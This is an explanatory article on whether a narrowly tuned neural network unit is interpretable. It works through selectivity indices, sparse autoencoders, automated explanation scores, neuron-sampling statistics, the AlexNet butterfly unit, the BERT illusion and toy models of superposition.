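# Does narrow tuning show that a neural network unit is interpretable?

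## What is measured when a unit is called selective, and what is inferred

A neural network, whether a brain or software, consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Some units respond strongly to only a small share of the network's inputs, and researchers call these units narrowly tuned, or selective. They often name a selective unit after what it responds to, calling it a face cell, an edge detector or a sentiment neuron. Such a name already implies a good deal about what the unit is for. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, a study of image-recognition networks, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) remarked that researchers often use some measure of selectivity to explain what a network is "doing". Whether selectivity can explain this depends on several separate claims, which the field's everyday vocabulary does not clearly distinguish.

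### Units, activations and tuning curves

A unit is one component of a network that takes a single numerical value, its activation, for each input. The simplest kind is a neuron, which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron's activation is zero on some inputs and positive on others. Image networks also contain convolutional filters, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture and so produce a map of values. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, treated each such map as one unit and averaged over it to get one number per image. A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and a unit has one activation per token.

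"Tuning" is a term from neuroscience. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines a tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. The classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings in the visual cortex of cats, where many neurons fire most for an edge at one angle and less as the edge rotates away from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) compares such a neuron to a radio set to one station. A neuron with a flat curve is not tuned to that property, and a neuron with a narrow bell is narrowly tuned.

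Even here, where the stimulus varies along one dimension, the peak of the curve is a poor guide to the neuron's role. Neuroscientists usually label a neuron by the stimulus at its peak, but the slope there is zero, so the neuron barely distinguishes neighboring angles. Butts and Goldman calculated which stimuli a neuron with a typical bell-shaped curve encodes best. When the firing had little noise, these were the angles 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times the noise, it was the peak itself. The same tuning curve can therefore be compatible with two different accounts of what the neuron contributes. Kriegeskorte and Wei accept the curve as a useful first description but warn against treating it as a mechanism.

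Photographs and sentences cannot be ordered along a single dimension, so researchers studying artificial networks usually replace the tuning curve with a list, such as the unit's mean activation for each class of image or the inputs that activated it most.

### What drives a unit and what it writes

A tuning curve shows what drives a unit (its input side) but not what the unit sends on to later layers (its output side). The division is easiest to see in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron as reading from this stream and writing to it. The neuron's input weights determine the pattern of numbers that activates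 it, and its output weights determine the pattern it adds to the stream.

Gerstner and Schütze's running example is a neuron that activates when the residual stream contains the prediction that the next word is "review". If the neuron's output weights match its input weights, it strengthens the prediction, which they call enrichment. If the output weights point the opposite way, it weakens the prediction, which they call depletion. An enrichment neuron and a depletion neuron could have identical tuning. Across 12 language models, enrichment dominated in the early and middle layers, and later layers tended towards depletion. In the gated neurons of recent models such as Llama and Gemma, the activation can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output pattern. A single neuron can therefore push in either direction depending on context.

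The text that activates a component may also differ in subject from the text it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that activates mainly on text about competitive business and finance, and promotes the concept of war in what the model writes next. The component makes sense only when both are considered, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The paper also compares descriptions based on activating inputs with descriptions based on effects on the output. The input-based descriptions were generally better at predicting what activates a component and worse at predicting how it affects the model's text, with gaps as high as 15 to 30 per cent.

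### The class selectivity index

For image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues borrowed a measure of selectivity from systems neuroscience:

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation across all the other classes. If a unit averages 0.9 on photographs of tubas and 0.1 on everything else, its index is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The index is 0 when the unit has the same average for every class and 1 when it is active for only one class. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, so any unit that responds three times as strongly to its best class as to the rest scores 0.5.

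Morcos and colleagues concede that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. The mean response to a class also doesn't show how responses vary within it. A mean of 0.9 on tubas could come from a modest response to every tuba, or from a response of 9 to one tuba photograph in ten and 0 to the rest. Some researchers therefore set a threshold and calculate precision, the share of inputs above the threshold that belong to the class, and recall, the share of the class that lies above the threshold.

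Ordinary text has no ready-made classes, and the usual substitute is how often a unit is active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for instance, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025)

 counts a unit as dense when it is active on more than a tenth of tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so that features share units. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a second, auxiliary network that researchers train on a language model's recorded activations while the model itself stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language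 Models*, the autoencoder takes a vector of activations $x$ (512 numbers in the smaller of their two main models) and computes a longer list of coefficients, $c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$. It then rebuilds the original vector from them as $\hat{x} = M^T c$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each position in the list $c$ is a latent, which counts as a unit with its own encoder and decoder weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder weights as reading from the residual stream and the decoder weights as writing to it.

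The sparsity penalty matters for the argument about tuning because it trains an autoencoder to keep most latents inactive on any given input. So a latent's activity is rare partly because researchers trained for it.

### Automated interpretability scores

A language model has far too many units for people to inspect by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used another language model, GPT-4, instead. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure. GPT-4 is given five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a short description. Using only that description, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description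 has no predictive value. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8.

A description can sound right but predict little. Cunningham and colleagues list scores for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a description about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description. A score above zero doesn't mean much by itself either, since *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that an autoencoder with random weights scored markedly worse than trained ones but still had a mean clearly above zero. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline that produces them.

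The score also covers only what activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "activates on full stops" would get the same score in either case.

### Selective, monosemantic, interpretable, important

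A unit is selective if it responds strongly to only a small share of inputs or classes. It is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in French" or "a curved edge". The number of features depends on how finely one divides them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species.

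A unit is interpretable if a short description correctly predicts when it is active, across its whole range of activation, and what effect its activity has. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the GPT-4 descriptions against a version of this standard. It checks whether each neuron activates on all and only the inputs its description covers, and whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

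A unit's importance is how much the network's behaviour changes when researchers remove or alter the unit. The usual test is ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero or another fixed value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero. In a comparison of methods for studying brains and artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list two separate questions: whether a component responds selectively, and whether damaging it affects a specific function.

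Four invented units in a language model show how the properties come apart. The column on interpretability covers the input side only.

| Unit | Behaviour | Selective? | Monosemantic? | Interpretable? | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fires only on mentions of Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| B | Fires rarely, on Tuesday and on tubas | Yes | No | Only as a list | Unknown |
| C | Active on nearly every input; tracks the length of the sentence | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
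| D | Active on most inputs, with no describable pattern | No | No sign of it | No | Unknown |

Unit B fires on "Tuesday" and "tuba", which both begin with "tu". If it also fired on "tulip" and "tunnel", it would be monosemantic, and the right description would be a spelling rule. We assume here that it does not, but someone would have to test those words to find out. The last column is the same for every unit because tuning doesn't show how much a unit matters to the model. Later layers might not use A's output, and the model might fail badly without D.

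### The inference in four steps

Writers on the subject often run these properties together. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a theoretical paper, refers to "clean selective (*monosemantic*), interpretable neurons", which makes one property out of three. The habit is older than deep learning: neuroscientists have long argued over grandmother cells, neurons that would each stand for one familiar person or thing. Spelled out, the reasoning from narrow tuning to understanding goes like this:

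1. The unit responded to few of the inputs that researchers tested, so it responds to few inputs.
2. So it responds to one kind of thing.
3. Narrow units are the ones with a describable function, and broad units are not.
4. So knowing a unit's tuning explains part of what the network does.

Every step holds for unit A if the unit matters to the output. Step 2 fails for unit B, and step 3 fails for unit C. Because these units are invented, they show only that the steps can fail. Experiments are needed to find out how often they fail in real networks, and each of the next four sections tests one step.

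## From the inputs tested to all inputs

Researchers can test a unit on only a sample of the inputs it might receive. When they call the unit selective, the first step of the inference is to generalize from that sample to all other inputs. The reliability of this step depends partly on the size of the sample. Neuroscientists have the least choice about sample size, because a recording session with a human patient typically covers only about a hundred pictures.

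### A hundred pictures

Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region important for memory, in people with epilepsy. Researchers can then record from single neurons while the patient looks at photographs. Many of these neurons respond to very few pictures. A review, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describes a session with twelve pictures in which one neuron fired 45 per cent of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge. A neuron that responds to one picture in twenty would respond to none of the other eleven more than half the time (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57), so that session alone could not rule out that hundreds of other pictures would also trigger it.

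Testing with 100 pictures is better, but less so than one might expect. Suppose that a person can recognise 10,000 objects and that one of her neurons responds to 50 of them. A researcher shows her pictures of 100 of these objects, chosen at random. The chance that the neuron responds to none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The chance that it responds to exactly one is 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹, or about 0.30, and the chance that it responds to two or more is about 0.09. So if the neuron responds at all, it responds to exactly one object about 77 per cent of the time (0.30 out of 0.39). The researcher would then probably name the neuron after that object, having seen no sign that it responds to 49 others.

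Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, ran this kind of calculation in reverse, from the observed responses to the underlying rate. They defined a neuron's sparseness as the fraction of all stimuli to which it responds, and they began with no opinion about it, so that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. If a neuron responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density for each candidate value $\alpha$:

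$$f(\alpha \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,\alpha^{s}(1-\alpha)^{S-s}$$

When a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1 per cent, but its middle 95 per cent runs from about 0.24 to 5.4 per cent. In a person who knows 10,000 objects, the neuron could therefore respond to anywhere from about 24 to 540 of them.

One neuron's record can't narrow that range, but the records of many neurons together can, including those of neurons that never responded. If two neurons are tested with the same 100 pictures and neither responds to any, the rate they share is probably lower than either record would suggest alone. Waydo and colleagues therefore calculated the joint probability, for a whole session, of the number of neurons that responded to at least one picture and the number of pictures that drew a response from at least one neuron. They applied this method to 1,425 units from 34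 sessions with 11 patients. When they counted only responses at least five standard deviations above a neuron's baseline firing, the average estimate of sparseness was 0.54 per cent. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it was 1.2 per cent. They concluded that the true value most likely lay between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

A neuron that responds to 0.54 per cent of objects is, in one sense, extremely selective. But they also took an existing estimate that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, which implies that each neuron would fire for roughly 50 to 150 of them. The recordings that seemed to show neurons for single celebrities are therefore what one would expect from neurons that each respond to dozens of objects.

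The estimate has weaknesses, several of which Waydo and colleagues raise themselves. Some of the silent units may have nothing to do with recognising objects, in which case counting them makes the estimate too low. Leaving out half of them raised it from 0.54 to 0.9 per cent. The estimate could also be too high, because electrodes miss neurons that never fire during a session and because the patients saw mostly familiar people and places, which may evoke more responses than unfamiliar ones. On balance, the team treated its figure as an upper bound. The neurons might also signal that something is familiar or recently seen, in which case each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of items the memory system is currently tracking.

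The assumption that all the neurons share one rate is more doubtful. At 0.54 per cent, the model predicts that about 16 units will respond to something in a typical session, but the recordings had about 8. The responses were apparently concentrated in fewer neurons than a shared rate predicts. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the assumption on later recordings, which included 1,194 units from the hippocampus and used an average of 97 pictures per session. The best single rate, 0.26 per cent, implies that about 235 of those units should respond to exactly one picture and two or three units to exactly three. In the recordings, 113 units responded to exactly one picture and 17 to exactly three.

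A model with two groups of neurons fitted the hippocampal data well. In the first group, about 6 per cent of the units, neurons responded to 2.6 per cent of pictures. The rest responded to about 0.1 per cent. If there are 10,000 objects, a neuron in the first group responds to about 260 of them and one in the second group to about 10. The neurons that responded to exactly one picture include both kinds, although by the fitted numbers roughly seven in eight come from the second group. A neuron that responded to one picture might therefore respond to anywhere from a handful of objects to hundreds. Magyar and Collins note that these rates hold only for the class of stimuli tested, in this case famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, so neurons that rarely respond to famous faces might respond often to tunes.

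If a unit does not respond to any of $n$ randomly chosen inputs, then with 95 per cent confidence it responds to fewer than about $3/n$ of all inputs of that kind. After 100 trials without a response, the unit could therefore still respond to up to about 3 per cent of such inputs. Lowering this limit to one input in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, which is easy to run on an artificial network but impossible when recording from a patient's neurons.

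### The monarch butterfly unit

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and was one of the first deep networks to do so well. They ran about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded the activations of 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers: 233 convolutional filters in conv5, and 2,738 and 2,239 units in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7.

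With 721,536 photographs, a shortage of inputs is hardly a worry, but nobody can look at them all, so researchers usually look at the ones that activate a unit most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that networks trained to recognise scenes develop units that detect objects. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and asked people what the images had in common. The researchers counted the unit as a detector if more than three quarters of the images showed the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues approximated this test by using ImageNet's labels in place of human raters.

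Unit 1199 in fc6 scores high on two measures of narrow tuning. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies, a precision of .98, and its class selectivity index is .92. Someone who saw only these two numbers and the 60 images would call it a monarch butterfly detector.

The 59 monarchs in the top 60 images are about 5 per cent of the 1,241 correctly classified monarchs in the collection. The others are spread over the unit's entire range. The unit's maximum activation is 95, but its mean for monarchs is 39, and its activation is exactly zero for 72 of them. AlexNet still classified those 72 correctly, so it can evidently recognise a monarch without any signal from this unit.

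The unit is also active on other images far more often than its top 60 would suggest. Its activation is zero on 596,734 photographs and nonzero on about 125,000, or one in six of the total. A random sample of 100 of those 125,000 would contain about one monarch on average.

The selectivity index is high because it compares averages. With so many images at zero, the mean for all other classes is very low (about 1.6, working backwards from the index), so a class with a moderate mean gets a high score. In fc7, Gale and colleagues found 1,487 units with an index above .9 but only 14 with a precision above .9. The hidden unit with the highest index, .94, had a precision of only .11 on its 100 strongest images. Another fc7 unit had an index of .81 for maypoles and almost exactly the same for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest images was orangutans, at 14 per cent, so it would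 be hard to name the unit from its index.

### Rare classes and false alarms

One might still hope that the butterfly unit works as a detector at some lower threshold, where it catches most of the monarchs. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise with a measure called informedness:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Specificity is the share of all other images that lie below the threshold. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The best threshold for unit 1199 gives a fairly high informedness of .82, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the images above that threshold are not monarchs.

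The two numbers are compatible because the other photographs far outnumber the monarchs. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of monarchs and let through 8 per cent of everything else would have an informedness of .82. But there are 720,295 other photographs, so it would let through about 58,000 of them, compared with only 1,241 monarchs in total. The table compares this illustrative threshold with the one that Zhou and colleagues use in their test.

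| Threshold on unit 1199 | Monarchs that pass | Other images that pass | Monarchs as a share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 strongest images | 59 of 1,241 (5%) | 1 | 98% |
| Catches 90% of monarchs, lets through 8% of the rest | about 1,117 | about 57,600 | about 2% |

This is the base-rate problem, familiar from medical screening, where a fairly accurate test for a rare disease produces mostly false positives. Here, only one image in 581 is a monarch. However rare monarchs are, informedness gives 1 per cent of them (12 photographs) the same weight as 1 per cent of the other images (about 7,200).

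The term "false alarm rate" adds to the confusion. It usually means the share of other images that wrongly pass the threshold, which is 8 per cent in the example. Gale and colleagues use it to mean the share of passing images that are wrong, which they report as above 99 per cent. That is a little higher than their other numbers allow, though correcting it hardly weakens their point. Since 72 monarchs are at zero, the threshold can catch at most 94 per cent of them, and with an informedness of .82, at most about 98.7 per cent of passing images can be wrong.

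It is less clear how much the point counts against the unit, because any detector for something this rare has an extremely hard task. A threshold that catches 90 per cent of monarchs would have to let through only about 0.16 per cent of other images for even half of the passing images to be monarchs. At the illustrative threshold, passing raises the chance that an image is a monarch from 1 in 581 to about 1 in 50. That is too low to identify a monarch from this unit alone, but it is a good deal of evidence for later layers, which can combine it with the output of thousands of other units.

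Gale and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class. The best hidden unit, another one that prefers monarchs, scored 8 per cent. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019), the earlier conference version of the study, Gale, Blything and colleagues applied the same measure to AlexNet's output layer, where each unit is designed to represent one category. The goldfinch unit was among the best in its layer but scored only 8.4 per cent, about the same as a hidden unit that supposedly fails as a detector. Its score rises to 95 per cent after the final step, which turns the outputs into probabilities. Gale, Blything and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is too narrow, because it doesn't reflect the fact that almost all goldfinches activated the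 unit more than most other images did. A low score therefore can't show that a hidden unit has no clear function.

The same mixture of sensitivity and poor specificity appeared in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, where a different method had identified units as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues tested these units on 100,000 photographs, 300 of them showing buses. One VGG-16 unit was active for 99 per cent of the bus photographs and 49 per cent of the others. For every unit they checked, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly were not labelled as buses. However, ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene with a bus in the background may count as an error even if the unit responded to the bus.

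Testers can avoid this problem by looking at the whole distribution of activations. Gale and colleagues used jitterplots, which show every image as a dot placed according to its activation, with the class of interest in a different colour. A jitterplot of unit 1199 clearly shows monarchs at all activation levels, with other images alongside them at most levels. When a plot is impractical, a tester can report recall as well as precision, say how many inputs pass the threshold, and examine a random sample from each level of activation, including zero.

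### Images made to order

Researchers can also find out what a unit prefers by generating images. In activation maximisation, a program starts from an arbitrary picture and adjusts it step by step until the unit's activation is as high as possible. Gale and colleagues used a version that keeps the pictures realistic by making them with a separate image generator. They made 100 pictures for each unit and showed them as a ten-by-ten panel to 333 paid volunteers. The volunteers said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. The study covered 3,299 units: 256 in conv5, 2,048 in fc6 and 995 in the output layer, which served as a check because the right answers were known.

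| Layer | Units where at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object | Of those, share where the name matched the class of the unit's strongest image |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 (hidden) | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 (hidden) | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output | 59.3% | 95% |

The method can work in the output layer, where people could name the panels for most units and the name was nearly always the right category. In the two hidden layers, people could name the panels for under 5 per cent of units. Even when volunteers agreed on a name for a hidden unit, it usually didn't match the photograph that activated the unit most. Everybody saw dogs in the panel for one conv5 filter, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity index was computer monitors.

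The study counts against picking out the few striking panels and presenting them as typical. It also shows that a panel everyone can name is weak evidence about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, since the program made the panel by searching for extremes. It does not prove that over 95 per cent of hidden units have no describable function, because volunteers were told to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, and hidden units may well respond to those.

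Whether AlexNet contains object detectors depends partly on the definition of "detector", which Gale and colleagues accept, calling it "a terminological point". A strict definition would require a unit to separate a class perfectly. A looser one would require only a threshold above which the unit responds to more than half of the class and more than half of its responses are to that class. They would accept a lower standard if someone defended it, but they think that "object detector" suggests a score higher than .08 on their strict measure. They describe unit 1199 as responding to some unknown feature that occurs more often in monarch butterflies than in other classes. If so, an orange flower that activates the unit might not be an error. It would count as one only on the assumption that the unit's feature was the butterfly, even though the 60 images that activated the unit most strongly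 were compatible with many other features.

### One neuron, three meanings

All of AlexNet's photographs came from one collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the effect of changing the collection. BERT is a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The team fed it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random sentences from English Wikipedia, and online novels. They treated each position in the list as a neuron, a looser definition than usual, and read the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

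The top sentences for neuron 221 looked coherent within each dataset, but no one list would lead a reader to guess the others. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which would suggest that the neuron represents song titles. On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium or a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

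The team then checked how common this was. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences came from the top of a neuron's range or were drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, against 14 per cent of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But both also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers that nobody would expect to stand for anything. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

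The result for random directions matters most for the inference, because if an arbitrary mixture of neurons yields a coherent list of top sentences as often as a single neuron does, a coherent list is no evidence that the neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result to the geometry of BERT's representations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Sentences from different sources also occupy regions so separate that a simple classifier could usually tell which source a sentence came from. The furthest Quora sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood than the furthest sentences from novels.

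Unusual sentences make this worse. The most distant 1 per cent of Quora sentences filled 48 per cent of the places on the neurons' top-ten lists, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared on 56 of the lists. But the effect persisted when the team removed the most distant 10 per cent, so outliers can't be the whole explanation. Human readers also contributed, as the most generous annotator found almost three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

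Some of what the neurons encode carried over from one source to another. The team divided each neuron's range into five bands of activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from the bottom band to the top. In any one source, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, far above the 1.7 per cent expected by chance. The trend held in all four sources for 1.9 per cent of pairs. That is roughly one in fifteen of the trends visible on Quora alone, but far more than chance would produce across four sources. BERT's neurons apparently do have some stable meaning, much of it connected with common words such as "can" and "is", but reading top-ten lists is a poor way to find it.

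The experiment covers one model and mainly its final layer, with only an informal look at two earlier ones. The 768 positions also summarize whole sentences, whereas most work on language models examines units that have an activation for each token. So the study doesn't establish how often descriptions of such units would change with the dataset, but it does give an easy way to find out. A tester can write a description from one source and see whether it predicts the unit's activations on another. For comparison, the tester can apply the same procedure to the top examples of random directions and to randomly drawn sentences. If a description of neuron 221 based on Quora fails on novels, it may still be a fair account of how the neuron behaves on Quora, but not of how it behaves in general.

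## A rarely active unit can respond to unrelated things

Suppose a tester has avoided the sampling problems and knows that a unit is active on only a small share of its possible inputs. Step 2 of the inference is that those inputs are all of one kind. Unit B, which fires on "Tuesday" and on tubas, is an invented counterexample. A tester would want to know whether the usual measures could detect a real one.

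The class selectivity index would mostly miss it. Take a classifier with 1,000 classes and a unit that responds equally to $k$ of them, with a mean activation of 1, and not at all to the rest. Its mean for all classes but the best is $(k-1)/999$, so

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{1 - \frac{k-1}{999}}{1 + \frac{k-1}{999}} = \frac{1000-k}{998+k}$$

| Classes the unit responds to equally | Index |
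|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 334 | 0.50 |

A researcher who treats any unit that scores above 0.9 as a detector for its best class could therefore be accepting units that respond equally strongly to fifty classes. The AlexNet unit that scored .81 for maypoles and almost the same for chainsaws scored about as high as a unit that responds equally to 106 classes. Measuring precision would reveal the problem, because if the fifty classes are equally common, only 2 per cent of the images that activate the unit belong to any one of them.

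The index also doesn't account for how the classes relate to each other. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. A unit that responded equally to a hundred breeds would score 0.82, the same as a unit that responded equally to a hundred unrelated objects, although most people would say that the dog unit responds to one thing.

### Mixed units in real networks

Some units respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a well-known example from the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a unit that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

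Not every unit with several triggers is polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many different types of feature. It reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated. A kitchen unit that responds to ovens and sinks would be multifaceted but not polysemantic. Neuroscientists use a broader term, mixed selectivity.

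Since a unit's strongest examples can mislead, as the monarch unit's did, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range into eleven equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them. A team member then rated how interpretable each interval was, without knowing whether it came from a neuron or a sparse autoencoder latent. The median score for neurons was 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not even form a hypothesis.

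### Why rare features end up sharing units

The best-known explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, that is, as a particular pattern over its units. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a network uses these extra directions, it can represent more features than it has units. The price is interference, since when one feature is present, the network's readings for the others shift slightly as well. (Psychologists' "superposition catastrophe" is a different problem, the ambiguity of several distributed patterns active at once.)

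Interference is most harmful when several features that share units are present together, and rare features seldom are. Two independent features that each occur in 0.1 per cent of inputs occur together in one input in a million, compared with one in a hundred if each occurred in 10 per cent of inputs. Sharing units therefore does little harm when features are rare, and it lets the network represent more features, each of which improves its output.

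### The toy model, step by step

To show that trained networks really do this, Elhage and colleagues built a network so small that they could inspect every weight. They made up the data, so they knew what the features were. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Feature $i$ is absent ($x_i = 0$) with probability $S$, and otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

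$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature $i$, and the bias $b$ raises or lowers each output. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

The network had five hidden numbers to represent 20 features. When the features were always present, it gave each of the five most important ones its own direction and ignored the other fifteen. When the team made the features rarer, the network began storing extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The less important features started sharing first, and when features were very rare, all 20 shared.

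The smallest version, with two features and one hidden number, shows why. Assume that the features are equally important and that each is present with probability $p$. The network could use the number for feature 1 alone and always guess the average for feature 2. Its expected loss is then the variance of feature 2, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could record feature 1 as a positive value and feature 2 as a negative one, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and output $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If both are present, the features partly cancel, and each output falls short by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6, and both features are present with probability $p^2$, so the expected loss over the two outputs is $p^2/3$.

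| How often each feature is present | Loss if one feature has the number to itself | Loss if the two share it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 1 input in 10 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 0.00033 | 0.00000033 |

Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and about a thousand times better when $p$ is 1/1,000. Elhage and colleagues varied the rarity and relative importance of the features and found a sharp switch between the two arrangements, both in theory and in trained networks.

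Recovering two rare features from one number depends on ReLU. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that any purely linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unrecovered, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the unrecovered share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

ReLU and the bias also make more crowded arrangements possible. With two hidden numbers and five rare features, the five directions form a regular pentagon. When one feature is present alone at full strength, its two neighbours on the pentagon register at 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the other two at −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings. Lengthening the directions and adding a bias of about −0.45 brings the 0.31 readings to zero and keeps the true feature at 1. But the same bias also removes a feature present at a strength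 of 0.3, so this arrangement loses weak signals.

In the models described so far, the hidden layer has no activation function, so an individual hidden unit need not represent anything. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied ReLU to the hidden layer too, which makes features more likely to align with individual units. They trained this version with ten features and five hidden units.

| How often each feature is present | What the five units represent |
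|---|---|
| At least half of inputs | One feature each |
| 20 to 50 per cent | Three units have one feature each; two units share three features |
| 15 per cent | Two units have one feature each; three units share five |
| 12 per cent | One unit has one feature; four units share six |
| 5 to 8 per cent | All five units are mixed and share eight features |
| 4 per cent or less | Each feature is a pair of units |

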